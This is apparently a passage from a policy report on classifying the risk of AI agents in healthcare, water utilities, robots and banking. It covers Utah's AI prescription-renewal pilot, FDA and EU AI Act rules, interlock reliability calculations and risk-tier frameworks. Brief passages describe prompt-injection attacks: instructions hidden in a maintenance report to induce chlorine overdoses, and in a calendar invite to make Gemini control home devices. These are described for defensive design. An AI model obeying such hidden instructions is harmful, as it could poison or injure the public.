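In effect, renewals start in a strict risk tier and move to lighter ones as evidence accumulates. The contract measures that evidence by the number of patients across the whole pilot, but Nonalgorithmic describes 250 requests in each group of medicines. The contract lists nine groups, so counting by group would require 2,250 advance reviews before every group had moved to a lighter tier.

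Counting by group is safer than using a single count. If most of the first 250 patients wanted blood-pressure pills, a single count could end advance review for blood thinners that the system had barely handled. But the groups are still broad. The cardiovascular group includes both atorvastatin, a common cholesterol pill, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms but can also cause dangerous ones.

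The contract lists agreement between doctors and the AI as a benchmark but sets no pass mark. In Utah's similar pilot with Legion, a mental-health company, the pass mark is agreement in more than 98 percent of the first 250 requests and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. That allows at most four disagreements in the first batch and nine in the second.

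If reviewers find no dangerous errors in 250 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2 percent, or 1,200 dangerous renewals in every 100,000. This upper limit, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, is about three divided by the number of cases reviewed. After 1,250 cases without a dangerous error, it falls to about 240 in every 100,000.

The office's May memo proposed that some medicines trigger stricter rules regardless of the AI's average score. It would remove flecainide from the list. Before renewing certain blood thinners, the system would have to ask about bleeding, recent painkillers and planned surgery, and send the case to a doctor if any answer was worrying. Patients on these drugs would also need current laboratory results and a doctor's visit at about 90 days. The system could not automatically renew short courses of steroids.

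### What the results measure

Before the pilot, Doctronic compared its AI with board-certified clinicians in 500 urgent-care telehealth cases. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinicians' in 81 percent of cases, and its treatment plan matched theirs in 99.2 percent. Expert reviewers judged the AI's performance better in 36.1 percent of the cases where the diagnoses differed. But treating a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a long-term medicine is still suitable.

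The first results from the pilot itself came out in May. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and that the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91 percent of them. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two supported the renewal in 97 percent of cases. When the AI did not recommend renewal, doctors agreed 69 percent of the time and considered it overly cautious in the rest.

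Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. At the same rates, 1,000 requests would produce these results:

- The AI would recommend 720 renewals. The first doctor would question about 65 of them, and the second doctor would also question about 22.
- The AI would decline to renew the other 280, and doctors would consider about 87 of those decisions overly cautious.

In phase one, doctors can stop those 22 renewals. In phase three, a 10 percent sample would probably include only two of them, and the patients might already have the medicine.

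The 97 percent figure is biased in the system's favor because the second doctor saw only cases that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged the cases on the information the AI had gathered, so they could also have missed the man's kidney test.

Later figures show that Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January to September and the AI completed fewer than 600, according to data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and Nonalgorithmic summarises. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, two doctors disagreed with the AI and raised safety concerns. If doctors reviewed all the completed renewals, those 13 are a little over 2 percent. Some patients may have given up or needed a doctor, so the low completion rate does not mean that the AI made mistakes in the other 1,700 or so requests.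 Doctronic reports no adverse events, and ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the data for the state.

About three months after launch, the state reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that there had been no serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence that patients were better off. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit.

Supporters cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30 percent of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, including its cost. Showing that the pilot has a benefit would require identifying patients who would otherwise have gone without their medicine.

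### Doctors' objections and the state's reply

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the programme immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that every renewal requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who skip this review may stay on outdated treatment for years. Public Citizen, a consumer group, supported the call.

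The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials wrote that medical professionals had vetted the system before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. They promised the pilot would not advance until it had shown consistent safety, and invited the board to review the data.

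This is a good answer for phase one, but it does not settle whether doctors should later stop checking renewals in advance. The American College of Physicians (ACP) objected in June that agreement between the AI and doctors does not by itself establish that the system is safe to use independently. Phase one is safe partly because doctors can stop a bad renewal, and the agreement rate does not measure what happens without that check.

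The state and the board have since formed a joint working group. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that in October Utah approved three more health pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review.

### Insurance and liability

Doctronic carries malpractice insurance, according to Nonalgorithmic, though its contract with the state does not require it. The contract protects the state against claims arising from the pilot and preserves injured patients' legal remedies. The state also agreed not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that relied on the AI, as long as the doctor did not deal directly with the patient.

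The company's terms of service could make those remedies hard to use. Under the terms the policy office reviewed in May, Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and damages were limited to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A patient paying $4 a month would pay $24 in six months, so the limit would be $200 even if a wrong renewal put them in hospital. The office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the limit for renewals.

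### How regulators grade medical software

Utah's scheme sorts renewals mainly by medicine and track record. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published a more general scheme in 2014. It assigns software a category from I (lowest) to IV, based on the seriousness of the patient's condition and the significance of the software's output.

A condition is critical if accurate and timely treatment is vital to prevent death or lasting disability. It is serious if timely treatment matters but the danger is less immediate, and non-serious if delay is unlikely to cause lasting harm. Software informs care if it supplies background, drives care if it guides the next step, and treats or diagnoses if it leads directly to action.

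The table applies these categories to four things an agent might do with a prescription:

| Agent's action | Significance | Hay-fever tablet (non-serious) | Blood thinner to prevent a stroke (serious) | Blood thinner for a new lung clot (critical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises the medication list | Informs | I | I | II |
| Drafts a renewal for a doctor | Drives | I | II | III |
| Sends the renewal | Treats | II | III | IV |
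| Changes the dose | Treats | II | III | IV |

Someone still has to judge which column a patient belongs in. The stroke-prevention column is for stable patients, and a patient with the same prescription who recently had a stroke might belong in the critical column.

Drafting a renewal is in a lower category than sending one because a doctor can correct the draft. But even a patient summary can do serious harm if it is wrong. If it omits a blood thinner, a surgeon may operate without knowing that the patient bleeds easily.

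The matrix puts sending a renewal and changing a dose in the same category, but Utah allows renewals and forbids dose changes. Utah's distinction makes sense because a renewal repeats a clinician's decision, while a new dose replaces it. A hospital could therefore require approval whenever an agent starts, stops or changes a treatment, or renews a medicine on a high-risk list.

### The FDA's line between advice and a device

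The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes software that supports clinicians' decisions if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a scan or a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It gives support or recommendations to a health professional.
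- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on it.

The FDA relaxed its reading of these conditions in guidance issued in January 2026. Under its 2022 guidance, software that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options generally counted as a device. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

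An agent that summarises a medication list for a doctor would probably fall outside device regulation, as would one that drafts a renewal and shows the doctor the records and guidelines behind it. An agent that sends the renewal or changes the dose itself fails the third condition because it is not advising a professional, so it looks much more like a device. Software that makes recommendations directly to patients also fails that condition.

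The FDA's fourth condition resembles the federal hiring office's test of whether an official independently reviews an AI's work. But the FDA's condition depends mainly on what the software's maker intends and what the software shows, so a product can meet it even if the doctor never opens the supporting records. A clinic therefore needs its own way to check that doctors do the review.

Utah cannot waive federal law. But the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in the pilot, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

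### Administrative actions that can injure

The 2016 law also excludes software for administrative work such as scheduling and billing. An agent that only books appointments is therefore not a medical device, but its mistakes can still injure patients.

Ordinary software has harmed patients by misdirecting clinicians' orders. In October 2020 a US Department of Veterans Affairs hospital in Spokane, Washington, began using a new electronic record system. When an order had a destination the system did not recognise, the system sent it to a queue that staff did not know about. The department's inspector general found in 2022 that the system had failed to deliver more than 11,000 orders for tests, referrals and appointments by June 2021. Clinical reviewers identified 149 cases of harm. In one, a homeless man at risk of suicide never got the follow-up appointment his psychiatrist had ordered. He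 later called a crisis line with a razor in his hand and a plan to kill himself, and was hospitalised.

The clinicians had placed the right orders, so an approval gate would not have helped. They needed confirmation that each order had arrived and a warning when one had not. An agent that forwards test results needs the same safeguards. If it sends an abnormal cancer test result to a doctor who has left the clinic, its log may show a successful delivery even though nobody read the result.

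In 2024, the inspector general reported a death at the department's health system in Columbus, Ohio. A patient missed a mental-health appointment, and because of an error in the same record system, schedulers received no prompt to contact the patient and rebook. The patient died of an accidental overdose about seven weeks later. The inspector general concluded that the scheduling error and inadequate mental-health care contributed to the death.

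Requiring approval for every change to a calendar would overwhelm a clinic, so the triggers have to depend on why the appointment or message exists:

- **Cancelling or delaying a visit.** An agent can move a routine check-up, but staff should approve the change if a clinician ordered the visit because of an abnormal result, a new medicine or a risk of suicide.
- **Redirecting an order or result.** The agent should keep the task open until the right person acknowledges it, and alert someone else if they do not.
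- **Closing a patient's message.** "Cancel my refill, the pills make me faint" is an administrative request and a report of a side effect, so a clinician needs to see it.
- **Merging two patients' records.** A wrong match can give one patient another's allergies or medicines, so a person should confirm it.

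## Controlling machines and critical infrastructure

A pharmacist may still catch a wrong prescription, but a pump or a robot arm carries out a wrong command at once.

Suppose a water utility serves a town of 50,000 people. It adds chlorine to kill bacteria and aims for 1 milligram per litre, a target known as the setpoint. A controller, which is a small industrial computer, measures the chlorine and speeds up or slows down a dosing pump to match the setpoint. The utility could give an AI agent one of three kinds of access:

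- **Read:** the agent watches the sensors and reports anything unusual.
- **Recommend:** the agent suggests a new setpoint, and an operator decides whether to enter it.
- **Write:** the agent changes the setpoint itself.

Drinking water needs enough chlorine to kill bacteria, but not so much that it could make people ill. In May 2000, seven people died and about 2,300 fell ill in Walkerton, Ontario, after manure contaminated a well. The well's human operators had routinely added too little chlorine and falsified their records. A public inquiry concluded that continuous monitors for chlorine and cloudiness would have prevented the outbreak.

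### When the EU treats AI as a safety component

Under the EU's AI Act, the agent's classification depends mainly on whether it is a "safety component". The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment that also postponed the high-risk duties, clarified the definition. A component of a product or AI system now qualifies if it meets either of two tests:

- It fulfils a safety function, which means that the provider intends it to prevent or reduce dangers to people or property.
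- It puts people's health and safety, or property, in danger if it fails or malfunctions.

The first test depends on the provider's intent, and the second on the effects of the component's failure. The European Commission illustrates the second with AI that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Although meant to save energy, this AI is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. AI that only plans heating around a family's habits is not a safety component, because its failure would leave the house cold or raise the heating bill.

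The amendment excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as performance optimisation, automation and convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A vendor that sells the dosing agent as a way to save chemicals therefore cannot rely on the exclusion if a wrong dose could make people ill.

### AI in regulated products

Article 6(1) applies only to regulated products and their safety components, and only if an independent body must check the product before it goes on sale (a third-party conformity assessment). The safety laws in Annex I cover products such as lifts, toys, pressure equipment and gas appliances.

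The Commission's examples of safety components include AI that controls when a lift's doors close. It counts even if the provider only wants the lift to run efficiently, because a malfunction could injure someone. AI that recommends music in a connected toy is not a safety component.

Some product laws let a manufacturer do its own assessment if it follows official standards. The Commission considers that AI in these products can still be high-risk, because the law has marked those products for extra scrutiny. The amendment confirms that the manufacturer keeps this option even when the AI is high-risk. It also excludes products that need an outside check only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

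The utility's agent probably falls outside Article 6(1) if it runs on an ordinary server and is not part of a regulated product. It could still be high-risk because of where the utility uses it.

### AI in critical infrastructure

Point 2 of Annex III covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Commission's draft guidelines give examples on both sides of the line:

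| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Water | Pressure sensor in a monitoring system; prediction of sewage overflows that affect drinking water | No example given |
| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights; detecting heavy objects on weak bridges | Analysing traffic flow without changing anything |
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdown | Forecasting demand; warning operators of possible outages |
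| Gas | No example given | Predicting pipeline maintenance |
| Heating | No example given | Patrol robots that only detect problems |
| Digital infrastructure | Controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Predicting network load |

The draft also excludes AI used solely for cybersecurity, and AI in the nuclear parts of power stations.

Point 2 applies only if a member state has identified the operator as a critical entity under a separate EU directive. Member states had until 17 July 2026 to identify these entities. If the town's utility is not on its country's list, point 2 does not cover its agent, even though a wrong dose would harm just as many people. The vendor may not know whether a customer is on the list, so the Commission suggests that critical entities can require compliance in their contracts without revealing their status.

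If the utility is a critical entity, the agent's classification depends on its role. An agent that is the main detector of dangerous chlorine levels resembles the pressure sensor, so it is probably high-risk even with read-only access. If a separate alarm already detects those levels and the agent only warns earlier, the agent is closer to the outage example.

An agent that recommends doses is harder to classify. The Commission's draft treats AI that supports shutdown decisions as high-risk but excludes tools that flag unusual grid data for an operator to check, and the two are difficult to tell apart. The draft is also inconsistent about maintenance. It lists detecting worn parts as a safety function, then excludes predictive maintenance tools for roads and gas pipelines. Requiring a person's approval does not settle how the agent should be classified, as with recruitment agents.

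The Commission's draft guidelines could leave out an agent that writes the setpoint, even though such an agent has the most direct effect. For infrastructure, the draft counts only AI that directly protects its "physical integrity", and it excludes tools for optimisation. That test suits a bridge better than a water supply, since an overdose of chlorine can harm the public without damaging a pipe. The Commission published the draft in May, before the amendment confirmed that AI qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety. The amended law should prevail, but the Commission needs to make this clear in the final guidelines.

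The Commission also wants providers to consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. A utility with an independent device that stops an overdose would have a better argument that its agent is not a safety component, but only as long as the device works.

### The change for machinery

The amendment treats industrial robots and other machinery differently from most products by moving the EU's Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. AI that is a safety component in a machine can still be high-risk under Article 6(1), but most of the Act's duties no longer apply to it directly. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

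Some robots have a camera system that stops the arm when someone comes near. Under the original AI Act, the manufacturer of such a robot would have had to satisfy two sets of rules. According to EUROGIP, a French occupational-safety body, the manufacturer will now, in principle, not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

*Digital Omnibus on AI*, from KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety in standard-setting, describes the change as a late proposal that long remained contentious. A single set of rules is simpler for manufacturers, but the Commission may finish the new requirements late or weaken them, although the amendment requires a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. The Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027, so general machine safety rules will cover the robot until the new requirements are ready.

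### Official advice on AI in industrial systems

Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitors and controls physical processes, such as the utility's sensors, controller and pump. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA, jointly published voluntary advice, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*.

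The agencies warn that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because it may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can generate plausible but false information that misleads operators.

The agencies recommend limiting rather than banning AI's active control of equipment when no human is involved, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them. For the utility, moving the setpoint from 1.0 to 1.1 milligrams per litre is ordinary control, and an operator could approve it. Deciding whether to keep pumping after a high-chlorine alarm is a safety decision, so the agent should not make it.

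CISA and its partners also prefer systems that push data out of the industrial network, so that the AI has no permanent connection back in. The utility could copy its sensor readings to a separate server every minute and let the agent read the copy. This works for an agent that only reads data or makes recommendations, but one that writes to the controller needs a path back to it, which an attacker who takes over the agent could also use.

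The agencies also advise operators to:

- keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual control
- set performance limits at which the AI hands over control
- check the AI's output against other sensors
- keep practising manual operation so that staff do not lose the skill
- log the AI's actions under an identity of its own

False alarms are a risk too, because they distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. If the agent reports 40 harmless changes in chlorine each day, the operator may miss a dangerous one.

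The guidance on agents that CISA and five partner agencies issued in May 2026 is stricter in some respects. Until testing methods and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, according to the text quoted by TinyFish, which sells web agents. PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance* (2026) reports that the agencies recommend never giving agents broad access to critical systems and using them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This would seem to rule out letting an agent set the chlorine dose for 50,000 people.

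### How engineers decide how much protection is enough

Since long before AI agents existed, safety engineers have decided how much protection dangerous equipment needs by estimating how often something will go wrong, setting a tolerable accident rate, and working out how reliable the protection must be to stay within that rate. IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, divides that reliability into four safety integrity levels.

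For protection that has to act no more than about once a year, the level depends on the average probability that it fails when needed:

| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Failures in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10 to 100 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 to 10 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 0.1 to 1 |

If the protection has to act more often, the standard uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour instead. Each level also sets requirements for design, testing and maintenance, so a manufacturer cannot claim a level based on a probability alone.

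Suppose the utility adds an interlock, a device that automatically blocks a dangerous operation. This one has its own chlorine sensor, and it cuts power to the dosing pump and closes the outlet valve if the level gets too high. The utility wants to know how reliable the interlock must be if the agent recommends doses and an operator checks them. The figures here are illustrative:

1. The agent recommends a dangerously high dose 0.5 times a year, or once every two years.
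2. The operator misses 1 in 10 of these errors, so 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 dangerous commands a year reach the pump.
3. The utility can tolerate 0.0001 accidents a year, or one in 10,000 years.
4. The interlock may therefore fail at most 0.0001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.002 of the time, which is in the band for level 2.

Not every level 2 interlock would be safe enough. One that failed 0.9% of the time would still qualify as level 2, but it would allow 0.00045 accidents a year, more than four times the tolerable number.

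The result also depends on how often the interlock is tested. Suppose it develops a hidden fault once in 250 years on average, and the utility tests it every year. A fault would go unnoticed for about six months on average, so the interlock would be out of action 0.5 ÷ 250 = 0.002 of the time, which just meets the target. Testing it every two years instead would double that fraction to 0.004 and double the expected number of accidents.

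The required level also depends on what the agent may do and how carefully people check it:

| Situation | Dangerous commands reaching the pump each year | Highest acceptable failure probability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent recommends, operator misses 1 in 10 errors | 0.05 | 0.002 | 2 |
| Agent recommends, operator misses half | 0.25 | 0.0004 | 3 |
| Agent writes the setpoint without review | 0.5 | 0.0002 | 3 |

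Giving the agent write access therefore makes the requirement on the utility's interlock ten times stricter. An operator who approves by reflex has nearly the same effect. The 1 in 10 figure for the operator is reasonable only if they have time to react and information that does not come from the agent. If the agent misreads a sensor and writes a convincing explanation for the dose, the operator may repeat its mistake.

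### Why the protection belongs outside the agent

The least certain figure in the calculation is the agent's 0.5 errors a year. Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks from records of thousands of similar valves, but there is no comparable record for a language model, and its errors depend on the situation. It might work well on ordinary days and fail during a flood, when the readings are unlike any in its tests.

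Testing would take about six years if the agent recommends a dose every hour. It would make 8,760 recommendations a year, so 0.5 errors a year means one error in 17,520 recommendations. By the rule of three that applied to Utah's prescription renewals, the utility would need about 52,560 recommendations without a dangerous error to be 95 percent confident that the error rate is no higher than that. The vendor would probably replace the model several times during those six years, and each new model could have a different error rate. Simulations are faster, but they cover only the situations that someone thought to include.

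Attackers are a bigger problem for the method, because their commands do not arrive at random. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a maintenance report that the agent reads, and the instruction makes the agent recommend an overdose every day. An operator who misses 1 in 10 would let one through about every ten days. If nobody stopped the attack, almost any hidden fault in the interlock would lead to an accident before the next annual test. The utility would then expect about 0.004 accidents a year, 40 times the tolerable number, with the same interlock and operator.

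One response is to assume a much higher error rate for the agent. IEC 61511, a related standard for the process industries, does not allow engineers to assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. Even at that rate, the utility would need a level 1 interlock to back up its operator, so a vendor could not remove the need for one by claiming that its agent almost never makes mistakes.

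The more important response is to keep the interlock independent of the agent. The interlock should have its own sensor and a simple fixed rule, neither of which the agent can change. The protection then still works if the agent misreads a sensor or follows an attacker's instruction. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 also recommends against using AI to correct faults in safety software at safety integrity levels 2 to 4.

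In 2017, malware called Triton infected the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Staff had left a physical key on the controllers in the position that allowed reprogramming. The attack was exposed when the controllers detected a fault and shut down part of the plant. An agent with access to a plant's engineering software could create a similar opening, even if its task is only to update documentation.

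People make dangerous mistakes too, as Walkerton's operators did, and an agent that watched every reading might have noticed the missing chlorine. That is a reasonable argument for giving AI a larger role, but the utility can get the same benefit from an agent that only reads and warns. The inquiry proposed continuous monitors as the remedy, and these do not need a language model.

### Robots and buildings

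General-purpose language models can also direct robots. In October 2025, the research company Andon Labs published Butter-Bench, which tested how well models could control a household robot doing errands such as delivering butter. The best model completed 40 percent of the tasks on average, while people controlling the same robot completed 95 percent. Models have improved considerably since then.

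A high success rate can still leave many failures. A warehouse robot that makes 1,000 moves a day and gets 99.9 percent of them right will make about one mistake a day. Most of these mistakes are harmless, such as putting a box on the wrong shelf. The danger depends on whether someone is within reach, so factories use sensors and separate safety controllers to slow or stop a robot when a person approaches. A language model can choose which box to move, but it should not be able to switch off those controls.

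Stopping or moving aside is not always safe either. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software, which was not a general-purpose language model, then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after many collisions, but here the car should have stayed still.

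The risk of letting an AI agent operate a building's controls depends on the control, since lowering an office's temperature by one degree is harmless but turning off smoke extraction could kill people in a fire. In 2025, security researchers showed that an outsider could reach building controls through an agent by hiding instructions in a calendar invitation. When the user asked Google's Gemini assistant about upcoming events, the instructions could make it open the shutters or switch on the boiler in a test apartment. Google added defences after the researchers reported the problem.

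### Triggers for physical control

Four kinds of action need strict treatment, however small the amount of money or data involved:

| Trigger | Example | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|
| Writes to a controller | Raises the chlorine setpoint | Operator approves; the controller rejects values outside a fixed range |
| Disables an alarm or interlock | Silences the high-chlorine alarm while someone cleans a sensor | Agent has no access; an authorised person does it on site |
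| Moves equipment near people | Starts a mixer while a worker is inside the tank | Worker locks off the power; sensors stop the machine |
| Interrupts an essential service | Closes the main valve to a district | Operator approves, but the interlock can act at once |

A fixed range of allowed settings protects a utility no matter who sends the command. In February 2021, an operator at a water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the setpoint for sodium hydroxide, a corrosive chemical, jump from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. The operator reversed the change before it did any harm. Officials blamed a hacker, but the FBI later said it could not confirm an intrusion, and a former city manager attributed the change to an employee's mistake. A controller that rejected any setpoint above 200 parts per million would have blocked the command in either case.

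The utility also needs to limit the total change over time. If the controller accepts any increase of up to 0.1 milligrams per litre, an agent could raise the setpoint from 1 to 3 in 20 steps. A limit of 0.2 a day would leave time for laboratory tests to reveal a mistake.

An agent can control equipment without sending it a direct command. Suppose it recalibrates the chlorine sensor to report half the true level. The controller would roughly double the dose, although the setpoint would still read 1 milligram per litre. The first trigger therefore has to cover calibration files, schedules and any other data that a controller uses.

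Even a temporary change to an alarm falls under the second trigger. A worker may need to silence the chlorine alarm for ten minutes to clean its sensor, but if nobody turns it back on, the utility loses the alarm's protection without noticing. Whoever silences the alarm should monitor the chlorine level another way, and the alarm should turn back on automatically after a set time.

The fourth trigger involves a conflict between two dangers. Closing the main valve keeps overdosed water out of people's homes but could leave a hospital without water and firefighters without pressure. An agent should not weigh these dangers by itself. The interlock can close the treatment plant's outlet immediately because the town's storage tanks hold several hours of clean water, which gives an operator time to decide what to do next.

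## Combining triggers into a risk tier

Suppose a hospital gives one AI agent six tasks. The agent reads patients' records, drafts appeals when insurers refuse to pay, promises patients that the hospital will waive a $150 fee, bills Medicare, renews prescriptions, and changes the ventilation in isolation rooms, where low air pressure keeps infectious air out of the corridor. These tasks involve sensitive data, legal commitments and regulated claims for payment, and two of them could injure someone. The hospital needs a rule for turning these facts into a risk tier.

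Several organisations have published rules for combining triggers into a risk tier. They disagree about whether to rate the agent or its actions, and about how much weight to give one serious fact relative to many mild ones.

### Twelve scores and an average

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* scores a whole agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. Five of them produced the average of 1.4 for the bank's filing. The other seven cover what the agent has authority to do, which systems it reaches, what it remembers, whether it controls other agents, how sensitive its data is, whether it can combine harmless facts into sensitive ones, and how data can get out. The scores lead to one of three tiers:

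- **Low:** every score is 1 and the average is below 1.5.
- **Medium:** the highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5.
- **High:** any score is 3, or the agent runs with full autonomy while a person only observes.

| Scores | Average | Tier from the average alone | Tier under the full rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve 1s | 1.00 | Low | Low |
| Ten 1s and two 2s | 1.17 | Low | Medium |
| Eleven 1s and one 3 | 1.17 | Low | High |
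| Twelve 2s | 2.00 | Medium or above | Medium |

Eleven scores of 1 and one score of 3 average only 1.17, so the rule that any 3 means high is important because the average alone would barely reflect the 3.

The average score never changes an agent's risk tier. It is meant to separate low-risk agents from medium-risk ones, but an agent can average 1.5 only if at least one score is above 1, and that score already makes it medium or high risk. The average would matter only after removing the rule that a single 2 means medium risk. The framework's three medium-risk examples would then become low-risk, because they average 1.17, 1.17 and 1.25.

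Very few agents can be low-risk under these rules. A low-risk agent must keep no memory, use only non-sensitive data and have a person involved in every action. Of the 531,441 possible sets of scores, one is low, 4,095 are medium and the remaining 99 percent are high. Real agents are not spread evenly across those sets, but none of the seven sample agents in TrustX is low-risk, and four are high-risk. If most of a company's agents end up in the top tier, the company can't use the tier to decide which ones need attention first.

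The designers consider the objection that their approach is too restrictive, citing voice software that Britain's National Health Service adopted despite its high-risk features. They answer that early warnings help developers build safeguards, and that no number of low scores should offset a high one. This is a good reason for basing the tier on a single score of 3, but it doesn't show that they assign 3s correctly. One sample agent, which supports clinical or financial decisions, has an average score of 1.42 and is rated high-risk only because it uses regulated data.

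When a single score can determine the risk tier, one scoring mistake can put an agent in the wrong tier. The sample transaction agent makes purchases and payments, but it gets a 1 for its authority to act, a score meant for agents that only read or advise. Full authority to execute transactions should get a 3, and that correction could move the agent from medium to high.

TrustX also has a checklist of extra factors, including credit decisions and access to regulated data. The checklist influences which controls TrustX recommends but is not used to set the tier. Regulated data still affects the tier through the data-sensitivity score, but no dimension covers credit decisions, so an agent that refuses someone a loan is high-risk only if something else about it scores 3. No dimension directly covers whether an action binds the company or could injure someone.

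### Permitted and prohibited sets

In Hsu and colleagues' scheme, a bank writes an Agent Reliability Profile for each agent instead of calculating a score. The bank states how independently the agent works, the setting it works in, the actions it may take and the controls around it. Others can then test whether these statements are true.

The profile puts the agent in one of five autonomy tiers. At T0 it only reads or suggests, and at T1 a person starts each action. At T2 it carries out a multi-step task, but a person approves every material action. At T3 it handles the whole task and asks for help when it is unsure. At T4 it acts without approval inside limits that software enforces. A higher tier is not always more dangerous, since a well-designed T4 agent may be safer than a T3 agent whose human supervisor is unreliable.

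The twelve action classes run from reading (A1) to creating other agents (A12). They include moving funds (A9) and regulatory filing (A10), which is the only class the scheme marks as having legal effect. The order follows reversibility only roughly, because blocking a card (A8) is easier to undo than sending a message to a customer (A7).

The bank lists permitted and prohibited actions for each agent. In one example, an agent that investigates money-laundering alerts may read, analyse, draft and recommend, but may not close a case, file a report, freeze an account or contact a customer. The permitted list can include only part of a class of actions. For instance, a coding agent may propose a change to the company's code but not merge it.

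The bank can compare these lists with the agent's credentials. If the credentials would let the agent file a report, the profile is wrong even if the agent has never tried to file one. The bank also needs a default for actions on neither list. IMDA suggests denying any new kind of action until someone has set an approval policy for it.

The classes do not handle contracts well. An email that accepts an offer is classed as A7, like any other email, so a company that permits external communication also lets its agents make promises unless it adds a narrower rule. The scheme also leaves the final judgment to the company. Hsu and colleagues avoid a composite score because it could hide a critical failure, but a manager with 200 profiles still has to decide which agents to review first.

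### Checkpoints and lists of uses

Singapore's framework is less mechanical. IMDA lists five factors that affect how bad an error could be and five that affect how likely it is. Access to external systems is on both lists because it lets an agent do damage elsewhere and exposes the agent to attackers. Under reversibility, the framework includes contracts and sales, which are hard to undo because they create further obligations. The framework sets no weights or tier boundaries, so two hospitals could consider the same factors and reach different answers.

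IMDA's approval checkpoints are separate from this assessment. They cover irreversible actions, actions that may create liability, and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Checking for unusual behaviour can catch problems that a list of actions would miss. If the hospital's agent normally renews 10 prescriptions an hour and suddenly renews 300, the total is unusual even though each renewal looks ordinary.

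Stanford University's *Know Your Risks* classifies specific uses as high-risk, namely medical diagnosis aids, management of critical infrastructure, admissions screening, human-resources functions and "AI executing contract modifications at scale", provided that the system involves the university's administrative data, high-risk data or health information. A department can check such a list in minutes without scoring anything. But lists can be vague, and this one doesn't specify how many contract changes count as "at scale". It also puts customer-service chatbots in the moderate tier, although *Moffatt* involved one.

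Stanford's tiers also describe properties, and an agent can match more than one tier. For example, an agent that only reads patients' records fits the low-risk description because its access is read-only and the high-risk description because it handles health information. The cautious reading is that the higher tier applies.

Stanford partly makes up for this with a second classification, based on whether an agent serves one person, runs an internal process or deals with outsiders. It also advises human approval for seven kinds of action: external communications, permission changes, publishing, spending, deletions, deployments and updates to official records. If a department followed that advice literally, a chatbot in the moderate tier would still need approval before it sent an external message, which would be unworkable for most chatbots.

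### Why banks need their own scheme

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced 2011 guidance for US banks on model risk, the danger of losing money by relying on a faulty or misused model. The new guidance does not cover AI agents because, according to a footnote, generative and agentic AI are "novel and rapidly evolving". The footnote leaves each bank to determine suitable controls through its own risk management.

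The exclusion can mean that the guidance covers only part of a process. If an agent uses a traditional statistical model to score a loan application and then sends the refusal, the guidance covers the model but not the agent, so the bank needs its own method for rating the step that affects the customer.

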